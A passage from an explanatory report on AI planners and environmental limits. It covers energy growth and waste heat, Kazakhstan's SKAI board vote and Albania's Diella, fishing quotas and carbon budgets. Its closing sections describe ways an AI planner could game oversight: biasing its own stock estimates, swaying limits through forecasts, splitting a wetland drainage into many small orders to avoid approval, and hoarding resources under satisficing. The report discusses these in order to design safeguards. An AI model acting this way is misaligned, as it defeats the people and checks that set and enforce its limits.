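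This estimate is probably too low because the formula ignores changes in the atmosphere, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Balbi and Lingam say the same of their estimates in general. If the climate responds to waste heat as strongly as DICE assumes it responds to carbon dioxide, the warming would be about 1.8 °C. It would add to greenhouse warming and would occur even if the energy were carbon-free.

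The calculation assumes that energy use grows as fast as the economy and that the energy doesn't come from sunlight, which would mostly have warmed the planet anyway. Either assumption may be wrong. Nuclear power, including fusion, adds new heat, but a solar panel does so only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, with perfect panels that reflect nothing, the extra heat is 30% of the energy captured. At 30% growth, this would postpone the 1% mark by less than five years. Real panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so in a pale desert the heat they add can exceed the electricity they produce, though on dark ground they add hardly any.

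Solar power also needs land. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that panels on all the world's land could supply about 6,000 terawatts. The table shows how soon growing energy use would reach this and other levels. The table's temperatures come from Balbi and Lingam's formula and apply only if the energy is not solar.

| Energy use (terawatts) | What it would mean | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
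|---|---|---|---|
| 1,220 | Waste heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | 139 | 16 |
| 6,000 | Solar panels would have to cover all land | 193 | 22 |
| 10,500 | Waste heat warms the planet by about 6 °C | 212 | 24 |
| 20,000 | Waste heat warms the planet by about 11 °C | 234 | 26 |

Balbi and Lingam use 6 °C as a threshold because the ecologists Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw found in 2018 that rapid warming of about this size could collapse global biodiversity. In Strona and Bradshaw's models, many species die out because they depend on others that are already extinct. Mullan and Haqq-Misra separately calculated similar temperatures in *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018), with warming of 7 °C at about 12,000 terawatts and 12 °C at about 22,000.

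Nachtrieb and Smith extrapolate growth in energy use until the planet's surface reaches the boiling point of water, which takes 333 years at 3% annual growth and 67 years at 15%. The 15% is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, but they apply it to all energy use from the start. AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and starting from its actual share of energy use would add about 40 years. One of them works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and they call collecting solar energy in space the obvious next step.

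### What growth forecasters say about limits

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider physical limits "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth this century. They calculate that the economy could expand by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 even if every worker needed as much energy as the average person uses now. But a thousand times today's energy use is 20,000 terawatts, the last row of the table. At ten thousand times, waste heat would exceed the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. They assess only whether physical limits would stop growth, and growth might destroy most ecosystems long before that happened.

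Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold, to about 60,000 terawatts. That is half the sunlight the planet absorbs and ten times what the LessWrong post expects from panels on all land. Very little light would be left for plants, on land or at sea.

The LessWrong post estimates how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce its own equipment. If robots and AI did all the work and firms reinvested everything, output could double in about seven months with present-day technology. If the economy ran on electricity from today's solar panels, doubling would take about 17 months, because a solar power system takes a long time to make up for the resources used to build it. Thin panels designed to last only a year could generate the energy used to make them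 within days or weeks. The energy system could then double in ten days to a month, although other industries might not keep up.

These are upper limits, not forecasts. Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth* gives roughly annual doubling as the headline result and argues that competition would make restraint unstable. Just over eight doublings of today's energy use would require covering all land with solar panels.

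He also argues that raw material shortages aren't a hard barrier. The table in his post shows iodine and caesium running short at around 100 terawatts, but people could extract iodine from seawater and design panels without caesium. Copper is more of a problem because, by his figures, panels covering a little over a quarter of the land would use up the world's known copper resources unless engineers found a substitute.

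Mining the copper could also cause harm, even if there is enough of it. Miners process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. A system of 1,000 terawatts would need 884 million tonnes of copper, which means processing about 177 billion tonnes of rock. That is more than one and a half times the weight of all the raw materials people now extract in a year. Recycling could later supply material for replacement panels, but not for the first set.

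### Can damage fall while output grows?

Better technology could reduce the harm done by each unit of output. Economists call this *decoupling*. Decoupling is relative if damage grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute if damage falls while the economy grows.

O'Neill and colleagues expect decoupling to be too slow. They base this on Helmut Haberl and colleagues' 2020 review of 835 studies, which found that relative decoupling was common for materials and carbon emissions. Absolute decoupling was rarer, and the observed rates were too low for the large, rapid cuts that climate targets require. In 2023, O'Neill's co-author Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel identified 11 rich countries that had reduced their carbon emissions while their economies grew, even after counting the emissions from making imported goods. At the rates they achieved, these countries would take more than 220 years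 on average to cut emissions by 95%.

Optimists reply that past rates reflect weak policies and old technology. Solar power became about 90% cheaper in the 2010s, and AI might speed up other inventions. Andrew McAfee argued in *More from Less* (2019) that the United States had begun using less of many metals and other materials while its output grew. Critics say such figures leave out materials used abroad to make imported goods. In 2015, Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues counted those materials and found much less decoupling in rich countries.

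Energy efficiency would have to improve much faster than either side has observed to offset explosive growth. Nachtrieb and Smith report that world energy use grew by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024. World output grew by roughly 3.4% a year, so the energy needed per unit of output fell by about 1.2% a year. If output grew by 30% a year, energy per unit of output would have to fall by 23% a year to keep total energy use constant. Even if AI made efficiency improve ten times as fast, by 12% a year, energy use would still rise by about 14% a year. Waste heat would then reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about 31 years instead of 16.

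Heavy industry couldn't keep up even that pace for long. According to the LessWrong post, the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that the laws of physics allow, and this has hardly changed in decades. If they cut their energy use by 12% a year, they would reach the minimum in less than six years. The production web would have less room to improve than an economy that grew mainly through better medicine, software or entertainment, because it consists largely of companies that make materials, machines and buildings.

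Energy use is also only one measure of damage. Replacing coal with solar panels, for example, cuts carbon emissions but can take more land. The clearest success so far has been with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Their production has fallen by about 99% since the late 1980s, while the world economy kept growing. Industry found substitutes, but governments had also agreed to ban the chemicals.

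## Kazakhstan's AI board member and Albania's AI minister

In the production-web story, no government hands power to a machine. But in September 2025, Albania made a chatbot called Diella its minister for public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys roads, hospitals and supplies. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that a language model called SKAI had a vote on its board. Both systems seem to have done much less than their titles suggest.

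### What SKAI votes on

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, runs companies, while most such funds invest a country's savings. The Hungarian news site Origo's *Letartóztatták két óriásvállalat vezetőjét* (2026) lists the national railway, the gas company and the power producer Samruk-Energy among those it owns outright. The fund also has majority stakes in the electricity grid, the oil company KazMunayGas and Kazatomprom, the world's largest uranium producer. KazMunayGas produces about a quarter of the country's oil, according to The Insider's *В Казахстане задержали глав местного Фонда национального благосостояния и национальной железнодорожной компании*. Omirgazy's *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (2026) reports that the fund's assets are worth $96 billion.

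These companies have a large effect on the country's environment. Kazatomprom, for example, extracts uranium by pumping acid through underground rock, which contaminates the groundwater there. The board doesn't run the mines, but it makes the large financial decisions. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), a law firm's analysis, lists some of the board's powers, such as buying or selling stakes of 10% or more in other companies.

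Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) calls SKAI a "digital independent member" of the board. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, inside a closed computer system. The fund gave it the board's decisions since 2008, along with regulations and other internal documents.

The prime minister chaired SKAI's first board meeting on 17 October 2025. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, a figure that an ordinary spreadsheet could have produced. It also predicted that the fund would easily beat its purchasing plan.

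By early January 2026, SKAI had taken part in six meetings. The fund's digitalisation director said at a briefing that each meeting covers three to seven items and that SKAI gives a conclusion on each before voting. The six meetings would therefore have covered between 18 and 42 items. SKAI had voted in favour of practically all of them, as had the other members, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). The fund does not appear to have published SKAI's individual votes or the reasons for them.

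The board had six human members when SKAI joined. If everyone attends and a simple majority decides, SKAI's vote matters only when the others split three to three, so its votes probably changed no decisions. Its conclusions may have had more influence if the other members saw them before voting, but outsiders can't tell.

### Whether SKAI is legally a director

Kazakhstan's company law allows only natural persons (human beings) to sit on a board. An association of minority shareholders asked the financial regulator whether the rule applied to SKAI and published the reply in January 2026. The regulator wrote that the rule covers every joint-stock company, whoever owns it, and that an independent director must have professional judgement and personal responsibility. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports the association's view that the reply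 confirmed its fears.

The fund had argued that a special law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov replies that this law determines who chooses the directors, but doesn't change who can be one. He adds that the board sometimes votes by written ballot, which SKAI can't sign. If an employee signs for it, a court might regard this as delegation, which the law forbids. Ospanov advises investors to ask for a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision that SKAI took part in.

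Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company avoided this problem by making its own AI system, Aiden Insight, an observer without a vote. Whether SKAI still votes is unclear. The government's account of a board meeting on the fund's results for January to July 2026 doesn't mention it.

### The targets the board sees

That account, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (2026), gives the main figures reported to the board.

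| Measure | January–July 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 12.5 trillion tenge | 5% above plan |
| EBITDA | over 3.4 trillion tenge | 7% above plan |
| Net profit | over 1.2 trillion tenge | 4% above plan |
| Contracts with domestic producers | 694 billion tenge | 32% more than a year earlier |

None of these figures measures emissions, water or the state of any ecosystem, though the fund may track those elsewhere. Kazakhstan has promised to become carbon neutral by 2060, but a board member who saw only this table couldn't tell whether the fund was helping or hindering that goal.

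EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) is a particularly poor measure for a company that extracts natural resources. Suppose a company sells oil for 100 and spends 40 on pumping it, and its remaining oil loses 30 in value. Its EBITDA is 60, because EBITDA excludes the 30 lost by using up the field. If the company pumps twice as fast at the same cost per barrel, EBITDA rises to 120 and the field empties in half the time.

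The fund has nevertheless made EBITDA the target for its wider use of AI. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*, every company in the group had to use AI to raise EBITDA by 5% in 2026. Under that target, AI systems with different environmental effects all count as successes if they raise earnings. One system advises KazMunayGas on maintaining reservoir pressure so that it can extract more oil. Another forecasts wind and solar output, which should help the grid use more of that electricity.

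The fund also wants AI to take part in 70% of management decisions within two years. Managers could reach that figure by asking a chatbot about routine decisions and ignoring its answers, or by letting it make important ones.

At SKAI's first meeting, the board heard about a new solar power plant, a factory for wind-turbine parts and a plan for employees to plant about a million trees. The number of trees planted is another weak proxy, because it doesn't fall when the saplings die. The board also heard about two new gas pipelines. The fund's account of the meeting gives no estimate of emissions from the pipelines or the clean-energy projects.

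### What past decisions teach a model

A model trained on a board's past decisions learns what the board used to approve. If the board accepted 950 of its last 1,000 proposals, a program that always voted yes would match the record 95% of the time, and might appear to have an experienced director's judgment. If the papers for mining proposals never included the cost of contaminated groundwater, the record would also contain no case of the board rejecting a mine for that reason.

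SKAI's record of decisions begins in 2008, and ecological damage often takes longer to appear than such a record covers. Kazakhstan's best-known environmental disaster, the shrinking of the Aral Sea, followed Soviet decisions in the 1950s and 1960s to divert the rivers that fed it for irrigation. SKAI's underlying language model was probably trained on text about the Aral Sea, but it may not apply the lesson to a proposal whose papers discuss only revenue.

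The record may also make the fund look more successful than it was. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in December 2026 that, according to state auditors, the fund had removed missed targets from its development plan. Zakon.kz's *Изначальные цели создания "Самрук-Қазына" не были достигнуты* (2026) quotes the speech. If the board's papers have the same gaps, a model trained on them would underestimate how often projects fail.

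Better instructions could correct some of this. The fund could tell SKAI to estimate each proposal's effect on water and emissions, and to vote against any that exceeds a set limit. It is not publicly known whether the fund has done so. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would set SKAI's instructions and that outsiders would never learn the wording. That secrecy matters because changing only the wording changed a model's choices in Northen and Wang's tests.

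### What Diella does

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's public services website. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to a government description quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. This work involves issuing documents to citizens, not awarding contracts.

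Prime Minister Edi Rama then presented Diella as a member of his cabinet who would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) notes that critics found no details about human oversight or safeguards against tampering.

The Bulgarian report *В Албания заведоха дело срещу виртуалния министър* explains that the president signed separate decrees appointing 16 ministers but none for Diella. Instead, the decree appointing Rama as prime minister made him formally responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

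The Albanian government had not yet built the AI procurement system when Rama described it at a 2026 press conference, published by the Council of Ministers. Experts had written 450 pages of specifications, the World Bank had raised no objection, and the government was ready to start building. Diella is supposed to collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers, draft technical specifications, calculate the maximum budget for each contract and evaluate the bids. Rama promised that every step would be traceable and that anyone with an objection could have the whole process reviewed by hand.

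He also said that only 23.5% of Albanian contracts attracted a single bidder, compared with an EU average of 32.3%. Albania reached its lower rate before it had the new system. Rama partly credited savings to a central purchasing body that has taken over tenders from ministries, a reform that doesn't require AI.

### The investigation and the court case

The National Agency for Information Society, which built Diella, is part of a corruption investigation. Prosecutors suspect that people there steered contracts to favoured companies, partly by threatening competitors. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*, citing the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, reports that the agency's director and her deputy were under house arrest by mid-2026. The allegations don't concern Diella's decisions. But if they are true, an impartial AI evaluator would not have been enough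 to prevent this, because it can compare only the bids that companies dare to submit.

Anila Bisha, the actor who provided Diella's face and voice, is also suing over their use. She says she agreed to their use for an assistant on a website, never for a minister.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. The court rejected the request in October 2026 and published its reasons in November. It ruled that the decrees addressed one person, Rama, and created no general rule that it could review. It also ruled that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the powers of different institutions.

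The court also described Diella as a tool with no legal personality, so in its view the decrees had not made Diella a minister. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises the conditions the court set for any public use of AI. A technological system can't create, extend or take over an official's powers. People must supervise it and be able to suspend it if someone may have manipulated its data. The official legally in charge always remains responsible.

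Two judges dissented, arguing that the court should have decided the main question because a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the ruling did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. Diella therefore keeps its title, though the court has said it is not a minister.

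### Who is liable

The Albanian court's answer is clear in law, but it may be hard to apply. Rama says that Albanian tenders attract 3.7 bidders on average. Suppose Diella evaluates 40 tenders a day and one official has to approve the results. The official would have 148 bids to review in an eight-hour day, with just over three minutes for each. The official would be responsible for every contract but could properly check only a few, and would probably sign whatever Diella recommended.

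Manual review after a complaint would be most useful against unfair treatment of companies, since a losing bidder has a reason to complain, but it would do less to protect nature. Suppose one company offers to build a road across a marsh for €10 million and another offers to build it on a bridge over the marsh for €12 million. If price is the only criterion, the first bid should win, and a manual reviewer would confirm that decision. Someone would have to change the tender's requirements before the bids arrive to protect the marsh.

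In November 2026, anti-corruption officers in Kazakhstan detained Nurlan Zhakupov, the head of the fund, who had called SKAI's appointment a "quantum leap". A court ordered him held before trial. He has not been convicted, the authorities have not published the details, and nothing made public connects the case to SKAI. A court can question and punish a human executive, but SKAI has no money to pay damages and cannot be jailed. If a decision it supported caused a disaster, any liability would have to fall on the people who configured it, the directors who voted with it, or the fund itself.

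On 1 December, the government appointed a new head of the fund, and Tokayev called for its reform the same day. He said the fund writes its own purchasing rules, does the buying and checks its own compliance, and that 57% of its non-competitive purchases are between its own companies. SKAI was supposed to make the fund more transparent, though one vote could hardly have changed these practices. Tokayev still wants more AI. According to Qazinform's *Kazakh President orders Government to review Samruk-Kazyna management by March 2027*, he said AI should not become a toy or "simply a tool in people's hands". The Albanian court, by contrast, allows officials to use AI only as a tool.

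### The comparison with central banks

Democracies already delegate important economic decisions to unelected officials. Politicians may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election even if that causes inflation afterwards, so many countries let an independent central bank set the rates. A defender of AI in government could argue that a system like SKAI extends the same idea, because it doesn't seek votes or take bribes.

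Independent central banks, however, come with safeguards that SKAI and Diella lack. The Bank of England is a good example.

| | SKAI | Diella | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | No detailed public mandate | Honest and efficient procurement, according to Rama | Inflation of 2%, set by the government |
| Who decides | Seven board members, including SKAI | The official with legal authority | Nine named committee members |
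| Public record | General statement about its votes | Promised for the future system | Minutes and each member's vote |
| Who can overrule it | The other board members | The responsible official | The government, in extreme circumstances |

If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must explain why in a public letter to the finance minister. This doesn't guarantee good decisions or severe consequences for bad ones. When British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, the governor kept his job, but the public could see the size of the error and who had voted for which interest rate.

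A written mandate can also change in public. In 2021, the British government added environmental sustainability and the transition to net-zero emissions to the Bank's remit, although controlling inflation still comes first. People who thought this went too far, or not far enough, knew what to object to. A similar change to SKAI's instructions could go unnoticed outside the fund.

Even so, setting interest rates is easier to delegate than managing a country's oil, uranium and power. Statisticians measure inflation every month, and a central bank can usually reverse a mistaken rate. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate only when they can state a clear goal, and should keep major choices about values for themselves. How much groundwater to risk for uranium is such a choice. On Tucker's view, the fund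 could let an AI check whether a mine meets a published water limit, but elected politicians would have to set the limit.

Samruk-Kazyna could adopt some of the central bank's safeguards without changing the law. It could publish SKAI's instructions and its conclusion on each item, after removing commercial secrets. It could also give SKAI the papers for a past mining project twice, once as the board saw them and once with an estimate of the damage to groundwater, and publish whether SKAI's vote changed.

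## Fishing quotas, carbon budgets and limits set outside the optimiser

Fisheries and climate policy already work roughly as Tucker recommends. A government limits how much cod its fleets may catch, or how much carbon dioxide the country may emit, and companies choose how to operate within that limit. The results depend heavily on who measures the damage and who can change the limit.

### Dividing up a catch limit

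A *total allowable catch* (TAC) is the most that all boats together may take from one fish stock in a year. The crews still share a commons under this limit, so each has a reason to catch fish before the others do. Crews may also lobby for a higher limit, since they gain from it this year and share the later loss with everybody.

*Catch shares* give each boat, company or community a fixed proportion of the limit. The owner of a 2% share of a 50,000-tonne limit may catch 1,000 tonnes and has no need to race others for them. If the stock recovers and the limit rises to 60,000 tonnes, the same share allows a catch of 1,200 tonnes. Many countries let owners sell their shares, which are then called individual transferable quotas.

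*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 121 fisheries that had adopted transferable quotas with the rest of a database of 11,135. A fishery counted as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its previous record. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this definition, but the rate among those with transferable quotas was about half that of the others. In a simulation where every fishery had switched to these quotas in 1970, 9% had collapsed by 2003.

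They accepted Clark's case for profitable extinction as a theoretical possibility for extremely slow-growing species, but called it rare in reality.

However, catches are an imperfect guide to the number of fish in the sea. A catch can fall by 90% because a government closed the fishery to let it recover, and better boats can keep a catch high while the stock shrinks. Costello and colleagues acknowledged that a measure based on stocks would be better, but no global database of fish biomass (the total weight of a population) existed.

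Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues studied 345 fish stocks in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?* (2012), using estimates of the actual stocks where they could. Fleets over-exploited 9% of stocks under catch shares, 13% of those with only a fleet-wide cap, and 41% of those where governments limited fishing effort, for example by restricting days at sea. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the cap. Neither caps nor shares had a detectable effect on biomass. Essington and Melnychuk found the same in more than 150 fisheries, although shares did make catches steadier where fishers' rights were durable and secure.

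The effect of catch shares is also hard to isolate, because governments may introduce them in healthy fisheries, where there are profits to divide, or as an emergency measure in failing ones. *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons* (Isaksen and Richter, 2018) found that fisheries with and without shares were already developing differently before the policy began. After adjusting for this, it estimated that shares reduce the probability of collapse by around 7–8%. The effect took a decade to appear and was weaker for slow-growing species, which Clark's owner would be most likely to wipe out.

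Isaksen and Richter point out that a fish population's fate depends above all on the size of the total limit. Dividing a limit that is too high may make fishing more profitable without saving the fish.

### Ministers and the advice they receive

For most stocks in the north-east Atlantic, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises on the largest safe catch. The European Commission then proposes limits for EU waters, and national fisheries ministers decide, usually in December. Carpenter's *Landing the blame* found that ministers set limits 20% above the advice on average between 2001 and 2015. According to the New Economics Foundation's *Landing the Blame* (2020), about six in ten limits exceeded the advice between 2001 and 2019, although the average excess fell from 39% to 10%.

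*Taking stock 2024* (2024), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, examined a selection of catch limits set by the EU alone or jointly with the UK. It found that the share set above scientific advice had continued to fall, from 48% in 2020 to 24% in 2024. Ministers had still missed their own deadline, since EU law required overfishing to end by 2020.

In 2024, catch limits exceeded scientific advice for 9% of the stocks that fleets were trying to catch, but for 46% of the stocks they mostly caught by accident. For example, boats often catch scarce cod while fishing for plentiful haddock. If ministers set the cod limit as low as scientists advise, the fleet may have to stop fishing for haddock once it has used up its cod quota. The cod limit then has a high shadow price, and ministers come under the most pressure to loosen it, even though the depleted cod stock is the one that most needs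 protection.

The European Commission (2025) says that 81% of fishing limits for 2026 in the Atlantic, the Skagerrak and the Kattegat followed advice on the maximum sustainable yield, which is the largest catch a stock can support indefinitely. But ClientEarth's *Unsustainable EU and UK fishing limits fail to bring struggling fish stocks* (2025) reports that limits for several depleted stocks were again too high. According to the Blue Marine Foundation, the share of UK-negotiated limits that followed the advice rose from 34% in 2020 to 46% in 2025, then fell to 42% in 2026. The counts cover different stocks, so they can't be combined into one score.

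Even imperfect limits appear to have helped. In 2003, fleets were overfishing about two-thirds of the stocks of EU interest in the north-east Atlantic and nearby waters, compared with 31% in 2024.

Following the scientific advice more closely might not be enough, though. *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), an account by the German research centre GEOMAR of a paper by Rainer Froese and colleagues, says that scientists systematically overestimate fish stocks. FishSec's *Addressing shortcomings in the current scientific advice* (2025) says that ICES responds to requests from the same managers who set the limits. A scientist who is asked for the largest catch that avoids collapse will give a higher figure than one who is asked for a catch that lets the stock rebuild quickly.

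Froese wants a new institution with "the same level of independence as a central bank" to set the limits (quoted in idw, 2025). In *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?*, Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf (2025) describe his paper as an opinion piece about the poor state of Baltic stocks. They work at two of Germany's national fisheries institutes, which are part of the system he criticises.

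Enforcement is another weak point. Since 2019, EU boats have had to land nearly everything they catch from regulated stocks, and ministers set the limits assuming that they do. ClientEarth reports poor compliance. Crews throw unwanted fish overboard without recording them, so the true catch exceeds the limit and the next stock assessment relies on false figures, as happened with Soviet whaling.

Several countries share the mackerel stock, and each sets its own quota. According to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*, these quotas led to catches averaging 39% above scientific advice over 15 years. The stock is now below its critical threshold, although every boat could have stayed within its country's quota.

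### Britain's carbon budgets

The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 places five-year limits, called carbon budgets, on the country's greenhouse-gas emissions. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the size of each budget, the responsible minister proposes a figure, and Parliament votes on it. A minister who departs from the recommendation must publish their reasons. The government adopted the recommended level for each of the first six budgets.

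| Period | Budget (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Counted emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | 2,982 |
| 2013–17 | 2,782 | 2,398 |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | 2,153 |
| 2023–27 | 1,950 | |
| 2028–32 | 1,725 | |
| 2033–37 | 965 | |

Britain met its first three carbon budgets, though not entirely because of climate policy. The committee attributed much of the surplus to outside events such as the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Accounting also affected the result, because until 2020 the official total used Britain's share of a Europe-wide cap in place of the actual emissions of power stations and heavy industry.

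The law requires the government to set each carbon budget about twelve years before it begins. The ministers who choose it will probably have left office by the time it takes effect, so they have less to gain from making it lenient. Fisheries ministers, by contrast, decide in December how much their own fleets may catch from January.

A government could set the formula for a catch limit twelve years ahead, though not the tonnage, because stocks rise and fall. It might ban fishing whenever the stock is below 50,000 tonnes, and otherwise allow a catch of 20% of the amount above that. A stock of 80,000 tonnes would have a limit of 6,000 tonnes. Fisheries scientists call this a *harvest control rule*, and many fisheries already have one. If ministers broke the rule, everyone would be able to see it.

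The Act sets no fine for exceeding a carbon budget, but the government would have to explain why to Parliament and propose ways to make up the excess. Courts have enforced the duty to plan. In 2022, the High Court ruled that the government's climate strategy was unlawful, partly because officials hadn't told the minister that the policies they had quantified would deliver only about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth budget. In 2024, the court rejected the replacement plan because the minister had wrongly assumed that every policy would succeed in full. The government published a third plan in October 2025.

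Ministers can borrow up to 1% from the following carbon budget, or add an unused surplus to it. The committee advised against carrying forward the surplus from 2018–22 because that would have allowed higher emissions later. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the whole Act. Parliament would have to vote on that in public, whereas fisheries ministers can set quotas above scientific advice at a closed meeting.

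The budgets also leave out emissions from making imported goods. If a British steel mill closes and builders import the same steel from a dirtier mill abroad, Britain's counted emissions fall while global emissions rise.

### Keeping a limit out of an AI planner's reach

A limit on an AI planner would need independent measurement. If the planner estimates the fish stocks itself, an optimistic estimate will let it approve a larger catch, and training may reward such errors even if nobody intended them. A separate agency should run the surveys and withhold some of its data from the planner, so it can check the planner's estimates.

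Enforcement could be stricter than for human fleets. A registry outside the planner could hold every fishing permit and reject any order for more fish than the permits allow. This would work for orders that pass through the registry, but it would not stop a crew from throwing dead fish overboard.

The planner should also have no influence over the limit. Even without access to change the limit directly, a planner that advises the minister on next year's catch could affect it through its forecasts. Whoever supplies that advice should gain nothing from a higher catch.

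### Resource caps

O'Neill and colleagues propose physical caps on energy and material use, which could apply to producers or consumers. Governments could also limit the electricity that data centres use or give AI developers a *compute budget*, a maximum amount of computation. Companies would still decide how to use their share.

A cap on data centres' electricity use is relatively easy to enforce because the electricity is metered, but it would miss most of the damage an AI planner could do. A program that manages thousands of trawlers might need only a few servers. A useful cap would have to apply to the fish, timber and water that the planner allocates.

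The main weakness of any such cap is that it doesn't limit damage nobody measures, such as the extra water use in the two-good economy. A government can add caps as it discovers such damage, but some of it will be permanent by then.

Production can also move abroad. The EU has begun to charge for the emissions from making steel, cement and some other goods imported from 2026 onwards, which reduces the advantage of producing them in countries without a carbon price. A charge for destroying a foreign wetland would be much harder to calculate.

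### Stopping at enough

O'Neill and colleagues also want AI to *satisfice* instead of optimise. They define this as meeting several thresholds at once, where a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in another, and not pursuing any single objective to the extreme. Their thresholds come from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", whose inner ring marks the minimum that people need, such as food and education, and whose outer ring marks the planetary boundaries.

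Suppose a coastal region needs at least 40 tonnes of fish a week and 500 fishing jobs, and wants to keep the stock above 60% of its natural level. One plan provides 45 tonnes and 520 jobs and leaves the stock at 62%. Another provides 70 tonnes and 900 jobs and leaves it at 55%. A planner that adds up weighted scores, like the one that set fish prices, might choose the second plan. A satisficing planner would have to reject it because it leaves the stock below 60%.

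The thresholds don't determine which acceptable plan to choose. If the planner picks the one with the highest output, it is optimising again, within constraints. If it doesn't rank the acceptable plans, it may stop just inside the limits, as Strnad and colleagues' planner sometimes did, and a small measurement error could then lead it to exceed them.

Satisficing can also turn into maximising when the future is uncertain. A planner told to ensure that everyone has enough grain can always become slightly more certain by storing more, then by building dams to protect the stores. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this objection in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book from which O'Neill and colleagues take the example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. He argued that even an AI asked for a fixed number of paperclips might keep using resources to check that it had made enough.

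In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a partial solution called a *quantilizer*. It ranks plans of the kind that human planners would normally propose and picks one at random from the best tenth. Any plan is therefore at most ten times as likely as it would be under the human planners. If they would choose a ruinous plan once in 1,000 times, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 100. The guarantee is weak if human plans are already dangerous, as Soviet whaling plans usually were.

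Satisficing addresses a real problem, since most of the damage in the theorem about incomplete objectives comes from pursuing the last small gains. But the BioBlue tests of two small models suggest that language models may not satisfice reliably.

### Planetary boundaries as constraints

A government could require every plan to stay within the planetary boundaries. The world has already crossed seven of the nine, so a solver given all nine as constraints for next year would probably find no plan that meets them. The limits would have to tighten over time, as carbon budgets do, and someone would have to decide how quickly.

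Somebody would also have to divide these limits among countries. Suppose the world may use 80 units of a resource. Country A has 100 million people and uses 60 units, while country B has 300 million and uses 40. If each person gets an equal share, A may use 20 and B may use 60. If both countries cut their current use by the same percentage, A may use 48 and B may use 32. An algorithm can calculate either result but can't decide which is fair. Without an agreement, each country may choose the rule that suits it, and their shares will add up to more than the limit, as the mackerel quotas did.

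A global total can also hide local damage. Saving water in Norway doesn't help a river in Spain, so a freshwater limit has to apply to each river basin separately. The planner would then have thousands of constraints, which a computer can handle easily but monitoring agencies may struggle with.

### Human approval of irreversible actions

Under this proposal, the planner could adjust prices and routine orders by itself, but would need a named person's approval before doing anything that can't be undone, such as draining a wetland or building a dam. For most such projects, a few weeks' delay does little harm compared with a permanent mistake.

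Human approval is too slow for decisions made every few minutes. Google's cooling system avoids this delay by letting the software act freely within a safe range that people set in advance. This works when the range is well understood, but in an ecosystem the point at which damage becomes irreversible is often unknown until after a population has crossed it.

An optimiser might also avoid the approval requirement by dividing a project into smaller parts. Suppose its plan involves draining a 1,000-hectare marsh, and draining more than 10 hectares requires approval. It could issue 200 orders for 5 hectares each. Developers have long benefited from similar loopholes. In 1999, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken EU law by setting size thresholds for environmental assessments of projects such as peat extraction without considering their combined effects. An AI planner would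 need a limit on the total loss as well as on each order.

O'Neill and colleagues would go further, favouring "tool AI", which people use for specific problems, over systems that make decisions for them. A person would still make the decision, but might approve everything without reading it, which is also a risk with Diella's future tenders.

### Public objectives and the right to appeal

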